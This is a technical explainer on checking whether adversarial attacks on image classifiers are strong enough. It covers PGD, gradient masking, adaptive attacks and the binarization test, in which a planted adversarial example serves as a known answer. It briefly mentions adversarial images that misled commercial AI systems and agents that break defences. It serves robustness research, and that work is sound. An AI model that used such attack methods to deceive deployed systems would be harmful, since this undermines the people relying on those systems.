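# Testing whether an adversarial attack is strong enough: the binarization test and related checks

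## Why a failed attack does not show that a model is robust

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered within a permitted limit so that the classifier mislabels it. The change is usually so faint that a person would still label the picture correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the subject back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to create adversarial examples for neural networks.

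Since then, researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, which are changes to a classifier or its training meant to make it robust against such alterations. They normally support a new defence by attacking their own model and reporting how often the attack fails. A failed attack is better evidence of robustness when the attack is strong.

### The threat model and robust accuracy

No classifier is robust against every possible change, since an attacker with no limits could simply replace the cat with a truck. A claim of robustness therefore comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. For images, the most common one limits how far each pixel value may move. If x is the clean image and x′ the altered one, the attacker must keep

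$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon .$$

The symbol on the left is the l-infinity norm, which measures the largest single change. The attacker may therefore alter every pixel, as long as no change exceeds epsilon. Epsilon is usually 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Most evaluations also give the attacker full knowledge of the network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting).

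The epsilon-ball of a clean image is the set of all images within distance epsilon of it, and under this norm it is a cube. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its images have 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the cube has 3,072 dimensions. Even counting only whole-number colour values, the cube can hold 17 to the power 3,072 images, which is a number with about 3,780 digits. An attack has to search the cube because it cannot try every image.

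Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 CIFAR-10 models, published from 2018 to 2024, that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for epsilon = 8/255. The most robust of them labels 93.6% of clean test images correctly, and 75.28% after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The model's true robust accuracy is at most 75.28%, because every adversarial example that an attack finds is a definite error, but an image for which it finds none may still have one. Adding another attack can lower the figure but never raise it.

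### How an attack searches

Most attacks search the cube by following gradients. They use a loss function L(x, y), a number that is large when the network does badly on image x with true label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for every pixel value, whether a small increase would make the loss go up or down. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, championed as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone, starts at a random point in the cube B and repeats one update:

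$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, up or down, for each pixel value, and each value then moves by the step size α in that direction. Proj_B moves any value that is more than epsilon from the clean image back to that limit. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, it increases the loss, because it performs gradient descent on the negative of the loss. After ten to a thousand steps, the attacker checks whether the label has changed.

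PGD is a good attack on ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient methods would rarely find points with much higher loss, though they allowed that isolated points of this kind could exist within the allowed perturbations. The method still works. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used plain PGD on publicly available image encoders to make pictures that misled commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

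But Mądry and colleagues measured the shape of the loss inside the cube for normally and adversarially trained networks, and a new defence often changes that shape. How well PGD searches one network is therefore weak evidence of how well it will search another.

### Two readings of a failed attack

If PGD runs on an image and finds no adversarial example, either the cube contains none or the search missed it. The attack's output is the same in both cases. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, call this the critical issue in evaluating defences. When an attack succeeds, anyone can confirm the error by feeding the resulting image to the classifier, but a failed attack gives no similar way to confirm that no adversarial example exists.

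Attacks commonly miss adversarial examples that exist, often for mundane reasons. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined published defences, worked out why the original attacks had failed, and built better ones. Their cases cover most of the reasons attacks fail.

The best-known reason attacks fail on models that are not robust is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that do exist. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps abruptly, and the gradient describes the loss only up to the next jump. The adversarially trained version of this defence had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by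 averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

Sometimes an attack fails on a vulnerable network because it stops too early. One defence trains several networks to disagree with one another, and its original evaluation used PGD with ten steps of size epsilon/10. With those settings, an attack that starts from the clean image can push a pixel to its limit only if all ten steps go the same way. Tripling the step size cut robust accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps lowered it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250. Repeated runs and a second, quite different attack reduced it to zero.

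An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong loss. In one defence, the network compares its internal description of an image with a fixed target point for each class and picks the class whose point is nearest. The original evaluation used cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers train on. Cross-entropy is hard to optimise when the class scores lie far apart, and here the top score was near 0 and the others near −200. When Tramèr and colleagues instead used the distance to the target points as the loss, accuracy dropped from 24% to under 0.5%.

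Randomness in the defence can also weaken an attack, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. ME-Net discards a random portion of the pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. An attack that used one random draw per step reduced a standard model's accuracy to 35%, while averaging over 40 draws per step reduced it to 15%.

An attack can also fail because of faults in code. One defence, built on error-correcting codes, passed its outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms. These largely cancel mathematically, but in floating-point arithmetic they ruin the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues removed these functions, switched to a better-behaved loss and restarted the attack several times, and accuracy under attack fell from the reported 57% to under 5%. Zimmermann and colleagues found a simpler bug in another evaluation, which had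 not frozen the network's normalisation statistics, so the model changed while the attack was running.

These causes overlap. The faulty logarithms, for example, are also a case of gradient masking. Someone who reads only the final accuracy cannot tell any of these causes apart from real robustness.

### The record of published defences

The accepted remedy is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs for the particular defence under test. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defence papers included an adaptive evaluation in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To test whether defences had become more robust as a result, they chose thirteen from three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), covering a range of ideas, and circumvented all of them. Almost all of the papers proposing these defences had included an adaptive attack,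 though at least two had not.

A defence counted as "circumvented" may still have kept some accuracy. One detector-based classifier fell from 55% to 37%, and ME-Net combined with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%. Most of the others ended up no better than an undefended model. The thirteen defences are not a random sample, so they do not give a failure rate for the whole field. But they were selected before the results were known, and the teams behind twelve of them confirmed that the new attacks worked. The new attacks needed no new techniques. The original evaluators had the right tools but applied them badly, often by copying an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence.

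Copying attacks in this way is a poor strategy because, as Tramèr and colleagues state in an informal theorem, for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. An attack's past successes therefore do not show that it is strong enough to test a new model. AutoAttack had been run on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that tailored attacks broke completely.

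NIST lists three kinds of defence that have held up better. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. Randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of an image and returns the most likely answer, which yields a mathematical guarantee within some radius. Formal verification tries to prove that no permitted change alters the label. The last two do not depend on failed attacks, since a proof covers every point in the region, including those no attack would find. Adversarial training has no such guarantee. The evidence for it is still failed attacks, but there have been many over the years, from people trying hard to break it. Mądry and colleagues invited such attempts from the start by releasing their models as a public challenge.

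All three defences have drawbacks. In a May 2026 review of the field, Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training remains robust in practice but scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one threat model to another. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and that the average robust model is 12 points less accurate. The guarantees from randomised smoothing typically leave out some changes that are too small for a person to notice, and formal verification is hard to scale to large networks. Because the reliable options have these drawbacks, people will go on proposing new defences, and each one needs an evaluation that readers can trust.

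### Testing the attack on a known answer

One way to check an evaluation is to build a stronger attack and see whether it breaks the defence. A success is conclusive, but each defence takes skilled labour to attack. Tramèr and colleagues thought that no automated tool could do this comprehensively. AI agents can now do part of the work. On *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that asks language models to break defences, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of real-world defences and 87% of those resembling homework exercises. The models tested included Claude Opus 4, from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But when a stronger attack fails, whether a person or an agent built it, the defence may be robust or the attack may still be too weak.

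A known-answer test avoids that regress. A laboratory checks its equipment by running a sample known to be positive, and a negative result means the procedure is at fault. Similarly, an attack can be tested on a classifier that is certain to have an adversarial example within the permitted limit. This classifier must obstruct the attack in the same ways as the original defence, because PGD easily breaks undefended networks and would pass a test that used one.

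The structure of neural networks makes this possible. Most classifiers split into a feature extractor, which is every layer but the last, and a readout, which is the last layer. The feature extractor f* turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. The readout is linear: it multiplies the features by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant for each class,

$$\text{scores}(x) = W f^*(x) + b ,$$

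and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. The machinery of a defence often sits in the feature extractor. The layers of k-winners-take-all do, for example, and a step that processes the image beforehand can count as part of it too. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore leave the feature extractor as it is and replace only the readout, with a two-class one that they train so that a particular point in the cube is an adversarial example. They then run the original attack, unchanged, and see whether it finds one.

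Zimmermann and colleagues compare evaluating a defence to checking a proof. Suppose someone presents a long proof that P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. A sceptic could try to refute the claim by finding a fast algorithm for one of the hard problems, but it is far easier to read the proof and point out that line 9 does not follow. P may still differ from NP, but the proof no longer gives anyone a reason to believe it. Critics of a defence have customarily had to do the harder thing and produce adversarial examples that break it. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that finding a flaw in the evaluation should be enough, because we should start by assuming that a defence is not robust. If the attack misses an adversarial example that is certainly there, its failure against the original model no longer supports the claim of robustness,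 even though the claim may still be true.

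## Building a classifier with a planted adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues build a separate two-class classifier for each test image. They make about a thousand randomly altered copies of the image, label one copy 1, and label the other copies and the clean image 0. They then train a new last layer to tell the two labels apart. The copy labeled 1 is the planted adversarial example, because it lies within the permitted limit but has a different label from the clean image. The evaluator knows its exact position but does not give it to the attack.

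These labels are unrelated to what the picture shows. If the clean image shows a cat, so does every copy. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) call the new predictions arbitrary in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, and always run the attack from class 0 to class 1.

An earlier defence had planted adversarial examples as a "honeypot" to catch attackers, but this did not work. Zimmermann and colleagues used the same idea to test attacks.

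### Sampling the points

The construction starts from a clean image x_c and the distance d that the threat model uses, which here is the largest change to any pixel value. The evaluator draws two sets of points at random:

$$\mathcal{X}_i = \{x_c\} \cup \{\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{N_i}\} \quad \text{with } 0 < d(x_c, \hat{x}_k) < \xi\epsilon$$

$$\mathcal{X}_b = \{\hat{b}_1, \dots, \hat{b}_{N_b}\} \quad \text{with } d(x_c, \hat{b}_k) = \epsilon$$

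The first set holds the clean image and the inner points, which lie inside the epsilon-ball, within ξ (xi) times epsilon of the clean image. The number ξ is between 0 and 1 and keeps the inner points away from the boundary. Zimmermann and colleagues set ξ to 0.95, which leaves a gap of 5% of epsilon. With epsilon at 8/255, no pixel value of an inner point differs from the clean image by more than 7.6/255. A smaller ξ widens the gap and makes the two sets easier to tell apart.

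The second set contains the planted points, which lie at a distance of exactly epsilon. For most defences, the researchers used 999 inner points and one planted point. These numbers affect how hard the test is, but an adversarial example exists regardless of their values.

A point is at distance epsilon when at least one of its pixel values has moved by the full amount. Zimmermann and colleagues use corners of the cube, where every value has moved by the full amount, because they make the test harder. To pick a corner at random, the evaluator moves each of the 3,072 values up or down by 8/255 with equal probability.

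### Training the new readout

Next, the evaluator passes all the points through the feature extractor f* and collects their features:

$$\mathcal{F}_i = \{f^*(x) \mid x \in \mathcal{X}_i\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_b = \{f^*(x) \mid x \in \mathcal{X}_b\}$$

With 999 inner points, the clean image and one planted point, this takes 1,001 runs of the network. The weights of f* stay frozen while the new readout g learns to give label 0 to the features in the first set and label 1 to those in the second.

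The new readout produces two class scores, z₀ and z₁. Only their difference affects the answer, so a single weight vector w and a single constant b describe the readout completely:

$$m(x) = z_1 - z_0 = w \cdot f^*(x) + b$$

The new classifier h applies f* and then g, and returns 1 if m(x) is positive and 0 otherwise. The bias b sets the threshold between the classes. The evaluator can move this threshold closer to the planted point to make the test harder.

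The readout must label all of these points correctly, and Zimmermann and colleagues skip the image if it cannot. With one planted point, a linear readout can separate the two sets exactly when the planted point's features lie outside the convex hull of the other points' features, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A feature extractor that folds or compresses the cube can push the planted point's features inside that hull.

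In the extreme case, f* gives the same features for every image in the cube, so no readout could separate the points. The original classifier would also give one answer throughout the cube, so it would be truly robust at that image. A skipped image is therefore neither a success nor a failure for the attack, and it should not count in the test score. An evaluator who skips many images should report how many, because the score then describes only the rest. Skipping was rare in the published experiments. It happened for a few images with one defence, and Zimmermann and colleagues attributed it to that defence's randomness.

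The whole procedure is short:

```
function BUILD(f*, x_c):
    inner    = x_c and N_i random points closer to x_c than ξ·ε
    planted  = N_b random corners of the cube, at distance ε
    clip all points to valid pixel values
    g        = linear two-class readout, trained on f*(inner) → 0

and f*(planted) → 1
    set the threshold of g
    if g mislabels any of these points: return SKIP
    multiply the weights and bias of g by one positive constant,
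        to match the range of the original class scores
    return h = g after f*

for each test image x_c:
    h = BUILD(f*, x_c)
    if h is SKIP: go to the next image
    run the original attack on h, starting from x_c with true label 0
    record a success if it returns any valid image x
        with d(x_c, x) ≤ ε and h(x) = 1

test score = successes / images not skipped
```

The attack succeeds if it finds any image in the cube with label 1, not just the planted point, and there are usually others near that point. The full version also runs a random attack on each classifier to measure how easy the test is. Zimmermann and colleagues have published a reference implementation in decision_boundary_binarization.py. When they tested other people's defences, they worked in the original code and changed as little as they could, so that they tested the attack as originally run.

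### Why perfect accuracy guarantees an adversarial example

The guarantee depends on only two of the 1,001 points, the clean image x_c and the planted point b̂. If the readout labels both correctly, then

$$h(x_c) = 0, \qquad h(\hat{b}) = 1, \qquad d(x_c, \hat{b}) = \epsilon .$$

The planted point is an adversarial example by definition, because it is within the permitted distance of the clean image and the classifier gives it a different label. This argument uses no statistics, and the only requirement on f* is that it returns the same features each time it is given the same image. Anyone can confirm the result by running h on the two images.

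Perfect accuracy on the training labels proves that the classifier is vulnerable, because the planted point's training label is 1. Under the threat model, every point in the cube should be classified as 0, the label of the clean image. A readout that gives the planted point its training label therefore makes the error that the attack is meant to find, even if it also labels 999 noisy copies of the image correctly.

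The readout must classify all 1,001 points correctly. A readout that always outputs 0 is right on 1,000 of them, an accuracy of 99.9%, but it has no adversarial examples, so an attack's failure against it would not show that the attack is weak.

Overfitting does no harm here because the evaluator never uses the readout on new pictures, and the guarantee concerns only points in the training set.

The inner points are included to make adversarial examples rare, and the guarantee holds without them. If they were left out, the readout could place the threshold halfway between the clean image and the planted point, or even closer to the clean image. A large part of the cube might then have label 1, and an attack could succeed there by luck. The inner points push the threshold away from the region where random guesses usually fall.

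Training on random points does little to stop an attack that follows gradients, however. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in images with random noise added, within the attacker's limit. A single gradient step still fooled these networks 86.2% of the time when the training noise changed every pixel by the full limit, and 90.4% of the time when it changed each pixel by a random amount up to the limit. It fooled the same kind of network trained without noise 89.4% of the time. Random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so it rarely moves an image far in the direction that would fool the network. This suits the binarization test, because training on a thousand inner points can stop random guessing from succeeding and still leave an adversarial example for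 a competent attack to find.

### Why the feature extractor stays

The test keeps the original feature extractor so that the attack meets the same obstacles as before, and the chain rule shows that it does. The gradient of the score difference with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x m(x) = J(x)^\top w ,$$

where J(x), the Jacobian of f*, is the matrix that records how much each feature changes when each pixel value changes. In the original classifier, the gradient of the difference between any two class scores has the same form, with a different vector in place of w. Both gradients pass through the same J(x). If J(x) is zero, or jumps from one point to the next as it does with k-winners-take-all, the attack runs into that problem in both classifiers. The linear readout adds no obstacle of its own, since it contributes only a fixed vector.

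An evaluator could also plant an adversarial example by retraining the whole network, but that would change J(x) and might remove the obstacle that made the original attack fail. The attack would then pass the test on a network that no longer resembled the defence.

The same reasoning applies to attacks that use no gradients. These attacks test many images and measure how the class scores or the label change, and those changes still depend on the feature extractor. Zimmermann and colleagues consider it an advantage that their test works with any type of attack.

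Replacing the original readout with w removes any properties specific to the original. If a defence classifies with something other than a linear layer, the replacement must be of the same type. Even when the original readout is a plain linear layer, the test must match the size of its scores.

### Matching the range of the class scores

Class scores, or logits, can be of any size. Multiplying all of them by the same positive constant leaves every decision unchanged, because the highest score stays the highest. It can still ruin an attack. Most attacks maximise cross-entropy, and for two classes with true label 0 its gradient is

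$$\nabla_x L = p_1 \, \nabla_x (z_1 - z_0), \qquad p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,z_0 - z_1}} .$$

Here p₁ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. Once z₀ exceeds z₁ by more than about 104, single-precision arithmetic rounds this probability to exactly zero. The computed gradient is then zero for every pixel, even if the two scores respond strongly to changes in the image.

Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the original model, and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

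Zimmermann and colleagues therefore rescale the weights of the new readout until its logits cover about the same range as those of the original classifier. Without this step, very large logits in the new readout would make an attack that works well on the original model fail the test. An attack that fails on the original would pass if the original's logits were very large and the new readout's were modest. The bias has to be scaled by the same factor as the weights, or the threshold moves and the planted point may get label 0.

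Some losses do not carry over to two classes at all. Croce and Hein proposed one that is immune to rescaling, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are the three highest logits in descending order, its value for a correctly classified image is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\ell_2 - \ell_1}{\ell_1 - \ell_3} .$$

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss can't be used with a two-class readout, because its denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits and the readout has only two. If the second-highest logit replaced the third, the numerator would be the negative of the denominator for every correctly classified image, so the loss would be −1 and its gradient zero. The version in AutoAttack, which aims at a chosen wrong class, also needs a fourth logit. An evaluator whose attack relies on the DLR loss has to use another loss, such as the difference between the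 two logits, and should report the change with the score.

### A worked example with pixels as features

This simplified example has no neural network. The features are the 3,072 pixel values, and for now we assume that each value can move by the full epsilon in either direction. We write an altered image as x_c + εδ, where δ lists the changes in units of epsilon. Each entry of δ lies between −1 and 1, and the clean image has δ = 0.

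The planted point is a random corner s, a list of 3,072 entries that are each +1 or −1. The readout direction is also s. This is a natural choice, because the inner points average out to roughly the clean image, and s is the direction from there to the planted point. Before the threshold comes in, an altered image scores

$$s \cdot \delta = \sum_{j=1}^{3072} s_j \delta_j .$$

For the planted point, every term is 1, so the score is 3,072. The clean image scores 0. For an inner point, each entry of δ is a random number between −0.95 and 0.95, with a variance of 0.95²/3, or about 0.301. The score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(3,072 × 0.301), or about 30.4. The highest of 999 such scores is typically about 98, which is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

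The threshold can go anywhere between 98 and 3,072. Zimmermann and colleagues generally placed it 99.9% of the way to the planted point, which here gives

$$98 + 0.999 \times (3072 - 98) \approx 3069 .$$

A corner that differs from s in one sign scores 3,070 and has label 1, while one that differs in two signs scores 3,068 and has label 0. So only s and its 3,072 nearest neighbours are adversarial examples among the corners. The chance that a random corner is one of them is 3,073 divided by 2^3072, or about 5 × 10^−922. For a random point from the whole cube, the chance of being adversarial is even lower, about 10^−8,852, because nearly all its entries would have to be close to their limits.

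An attack that follows the gradient succeeds easily. The gradient of the score is s at every point, so the sign of each entry gives the direction to change that pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, the largest possible change in the score is epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, and that one signed step of size epsilon achieves it. With s as the weights, that sum is 3,072.

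PGD takes smaller steps. Starting from the clean image, each step of 2/255 moves every value by a quarter of epsilon in the right direction. After three steps the score is 0.75 × 3,072 = 2,304, which is far short of the threshold, and the fourth step reaches the corner.

PGD often starts from a random point in the cube, in which case four steps are too few. A pixel value that starts at the wrong end of its range must move 16/255 to reach the right end, which takes eight steps of 2/255. After seven steps, about an eighth of the values have not reached the right end, which keeps the score at about 3,024. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against PGD with a random start and seven steps of this size, and used twenty steps for their hardest evaluation. The seven-step attack would miss the planted example here, but the twenty-step attack would find it. Their own network's accuracy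 was 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty.

The evaluator also has to build the cube with exactly the same epsilon that the attack uses. Some evaluations round 8/255 to 0.031, as Croce and Hein did in their experiment with rescaled logits. An attack limited to 0.031 can move at most 98.8% of the way to the corner, however many steps it takes, so it can score at most about 3,036. It would fail a test built with 8/255 regardless of its strength.

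| Attack on the pixel example | Score reached | Label 1 (threshold 3,069)? |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps of 2/255 from the clean image | 2,304 | No |
| Four steps of 2/255 from the clean image | 3,072 | Yes |
| Seven steps of 2/255 from a random start | about 3,024 | No |
| Eight steps of 2/255 from a random start | 3,072 | Yes |
| Any number of steps with epsilon rounded to 0.031 | at most 3,036 | No |
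| Any number of steps with a zero gradient, from the clean image | 0 | No |

The last row shows the kind of failure the test is designed to catch. Suppose the defence begins with a layer that rounds every pixel value to the nearest whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding leaves the planted point unchanged, because the clean image has whole-number values and the planted point is exactly 8 away from each. Its score is still 3,072 and its label is still 1. But a rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so it stays where it started. This happens for every test image, so the test score is 0, even though each image has an adversarial example that one run of the classifier would confirm. An attacker who knows about the layer can ignore it when computing gradients and reach the planted point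 in four steps, so the test distinguishes this stronger attack from the weak one on the same classifier.

The example also shows why the logits need rescaling. With the threshold at 3,069, the clean image's two unscaled logits would differ by 3,069. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy would then be exactly zero, and even the four-step attack would make no progress. Dividing the weights and the bias by 300 reduces the difference to about 10. The probability p₁ is then about 0.00005, which is easily large enough to compute the gradient's signs.

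The example is harsher than a real test in one respect. Because the readout direction is s, the planted point has the highest score in the cube, and the attack must get almost every sign right. A real network usually has far fewer features than pixels, so its readout cannot single out one corner that precisely. Suppose the features were 640 random, mutually perpendicular combinations of the pixel values, and the evaluator again took the direction from the clean image to the planted point. The planted point would then score about 640, while the best corner in the cube would score about 1,120. Signed gradient steps would move toward the best corner and cross the threshold after three steps of 2/255 instead of four, finding an adversarial example other than the planted one. A random corner would still have a chance of success below 10^−138.

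### Clipping to valid pixel values

In a real image, a pixel value of 255 cannot go up and a value of 0 cannot go down, a limit we have ignored so far. Croce and Hein's definition of the threat model requires an adversarial example to lie within distance epsilon of the clean image and to have all its values in the valid range, which is 0 to 1 after division by 255. Attacks normally clip their images to this range, so the evaluator must also clip the planted point before computing its features.

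If the planted point is not a valid image, the test can be impossible to pass. Suppose 300 of the 3,072 values in the clean image are at 0 or 255, and the random corner pushes half of them out of range. An attack that stays within the valid range cannot match those 150 values, so it can score at most 3,072 − 150 = 2,922. The threshold is 3,069, so every valid attack would fail, however strong.

If the evaluator clips the planted point first, those 150 values stay as they were in the clean image. The planted point then scores 2,922, with its own clipped changes as the readout direction. The evaluator must also clip the inner points, which raises their highest score slightly, to about 130, because a value at the edge of the range can only move inwards. The threshold drops to about 2,919, and four signed steps from the clean image still reach the planted point. The planted point is still at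 distance epsilon, because that requires only one value to have moved by the full amount. Since 150 of the values no longer affect the score, a random corner's chance of success rises, but only from about 10^−921 to about 10^−875.

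## Setting the difficulty and running the test

Every classifier built this way has an adversarial example, but the evaluator's settings determine how hard it is to find. If the region with label 1 is large, almost any search will find it, so a pass is no evidence that the attack is good. If the region is tiny, finding it may be harder than finding an adversarial example in the original model, and even a good attack may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues consider a test that is too easy more dangerous than one that is too hard, because it leads people to trust a weak attack.

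### Measuring difficulty by guessing

To measure how easy a test is, Zimmermann and colleagues also run an attack that does not use the network's gradients or scores. It draws random points from the cube and checks whether any has label 1. The random attack success rate (R-ASR) is the share of test images for which at least one draw succeeds. When the R-ASR is close to 1, random sampling is enough to pass the test.

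The R-ASR depends on the number of draws. If a fraction p of the possible draws around an image has label 1, the chance that at least one of N draws succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N .$$

With p at 0.17%, the chance that at least one random draw succeeds is about 3% for 20 draws, 49% for 400 and 97% for 2,000. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend drawing about as many points as the attack makes queries to the model, so a 20-step PGD attack should be compared with 20 draws. In their experiments, however, they made 400 draws per image for every defence. That gives random guessing many more tries than a 20-step attack gets. If an attack makes thousands of queries, 400 draws are too few and will make the test look harder than it is.

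Half of the 400 draws were uniform samples from the cube, and the other half were random corners. Adding corners raised the R-ASR significantly, and Zimmermann and colleagues considered the higher figure a more realistic estimate of the difficulty. Corners succeed more often, possibly because they move every pixel value by the full epsilon, while the typical (root-mean-square) move in a uniform sample is only 0.58 epsilon. If the class scores respond roughly linearly to the pixels, they vary 1.7 times as widely across corners, so a corner is more likely to cross the threshold. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026), which uses "binarization" in an unrelated sense, uses the same kind of noise as a baseline, with a random attack that adds or subtracts exactly 0.1 at every pixel.

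A low R-ASR shows that guessing does not work, but not that the test is fair to a good attack. In the pixel example, guessing was hopeless at a setting where some gradient attacks passed and others failed because epsilon had been rounded.

### What each setting does

| Setting | Published value | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner points per image | 999 (9,999 for one defence) | Harder |
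| Planted points per image | 1 (10 for one defence) | Easier |
| Gap between inner points and boundary | 5% of epsilon | Labels are easier to separate |
| Threshold position κ | 0.999 | Harder |
| Random draws for the R-ASR | 400 | Higher R-ASR, same test |

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on 512 randomly chosen images from the CIFAR-10 test set. Epsilon was 8/255 for every defence but one, which used 0.01.

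**Inner points.** Adding inner points makes the test harder, but only slowly. If the inner points' scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 typically lies 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 only 3.9. The amount of computation grows much faster, because each point needs its own run of the feature extractor. Building the classifiers for 512 images takes about 510,000 runs with 999 inner points and 5.1 million with 9,999. A larger set of inner points also has a larger convex hull, so the planted point is more likely to fall inside it, in which case the evaluator must skip the image. Zimmermann and colleagues used 9,999 points only for a defence on which random guessing remained too successful.

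**Planted points.** Adding planted points makes the test easier because the attack has more targets. These include images other than the planted points, because a linear readout gives label 1 to everything on one side of a flat boundary in feature space. If ten planted points have label 1, so does any image whose features lie between theirs. Zimmermann and colleagues planted ten points for one defence and do not explain the exception.

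The inner points come from a smaller cube that, in 3,072 dimensions, has only about 4 × 10^−69 of the full cube's volume, so practically every random draw for the R-ASR lands outside it. A readout that gives label 0 to the inner points will still usually give it to those draws, because the typical pixel change in an inner point is only 5% smaller than in a uniform draw from the full cube. Widening the gap between the two cubes should mean fewer skipped images, but it also trains the readout on a smaller part of the full cube.

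The published notation for the gap is inconsistent. In the main text, Zimmermann and colleagues use ξ, which is below 1, for the limit on the inner points. They use η, which is above 1, for the distance of the extra reference points that the test needs when a defence includes a detector. In the appendix they give η as 0.05 and ξ as 1.75, which contradicts these definitions, so they evidently swapped the symbols. The gap is 0.05, so ξ is 0.95, and the reference points lie at 1.75 times epsilon.

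A point planted at a corner of the cube is as far from the clean image as the cube allows. Its straight-line distance from the image is about 55 epsilon, compared with about 32 epsilon for a typical random point, so few random draws come near it. If an evaluator instead moved one pixel value by the full epsilon and chose the others at random, the planted point would look almost exactly like an inner point, and the threshold would have to pass through the region where random draws usually land.

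**The threshold.** Many different readouts can label all the training points correctly, and they differ in how close to the planted point they place the threshold. The number κ (kappa) fixes this position. Let a be the highest score of any inner point before the evaluator adds the bias, and let b be the score of the planted point. The threshold is then

$$t = a + \kappa\,(b - a), \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1 .$$

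At 0.999, the value in the pixel example, only images that score almost as high as the planted point, or higher, have label 1.

This formula is an interpretation, because the published description contradicts itself. Zimmermann and colleagues define κ as the distance between the threshold and the planted point, relative to the distance between the planted point and the closest inner point. By that definition, a κ of 0.999 would put the threshold right next to the inner point, where the test is easiest. But they also write that a larger κ brings the threshold closer to the planted point and makes the test harder. The formula follows this second description, which also fits their aim of making the test difficult. Their earlier workshop version gives the definition without the statement about larger values, so a reader who worked from that version could easily build the wrong test.

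This mistake should show up in the R-ASR. Suppose again that the scores respond linearly to the pixels. With 999 inner points, a threshold just above the highest inner score would be only about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean score of random corners. Between 3% and 4% of corners would exceed it, so 200 corner draws would almost always include a success. An evaluator who sets κ to 0.999 and gets an R-ASR close to 1 should check which end the threshold is at before attributing the result to the defence.

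Of all these settings, κ takes the least computation to change. Only the readout's bias depends on it, so the evaluator does not have to retrain anything. If they save the scores of the random draws, they can compute the R-ASR at every value of κ without running the network again, although they do have to repeat the attack.

### Three attacks on one defence

Zimmermann and colleagues varied κ and compared three attacks on a 2019 defence by Mustafa and colleagues that restricts the network's hidden space. The original evaluation used PGD, which left a robust accuracy of 32.32%. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, left 8.16%. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, left 0.71%.

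As κ rose, the test scores of PGD and AutoPGD fell, and so did the R-ASR, while FAB scored 1.0 throughout. The test therefore identified FAB as the strongest of the three attacks, but only when the difficulty was high enough. FAB's result implies that at least 97% of the images that PGD failed to break had adversarial examples. At an easy setting, an evaluator could have seen a high score for PGD and concluded that the defence's robust accuracy really was about 32%.

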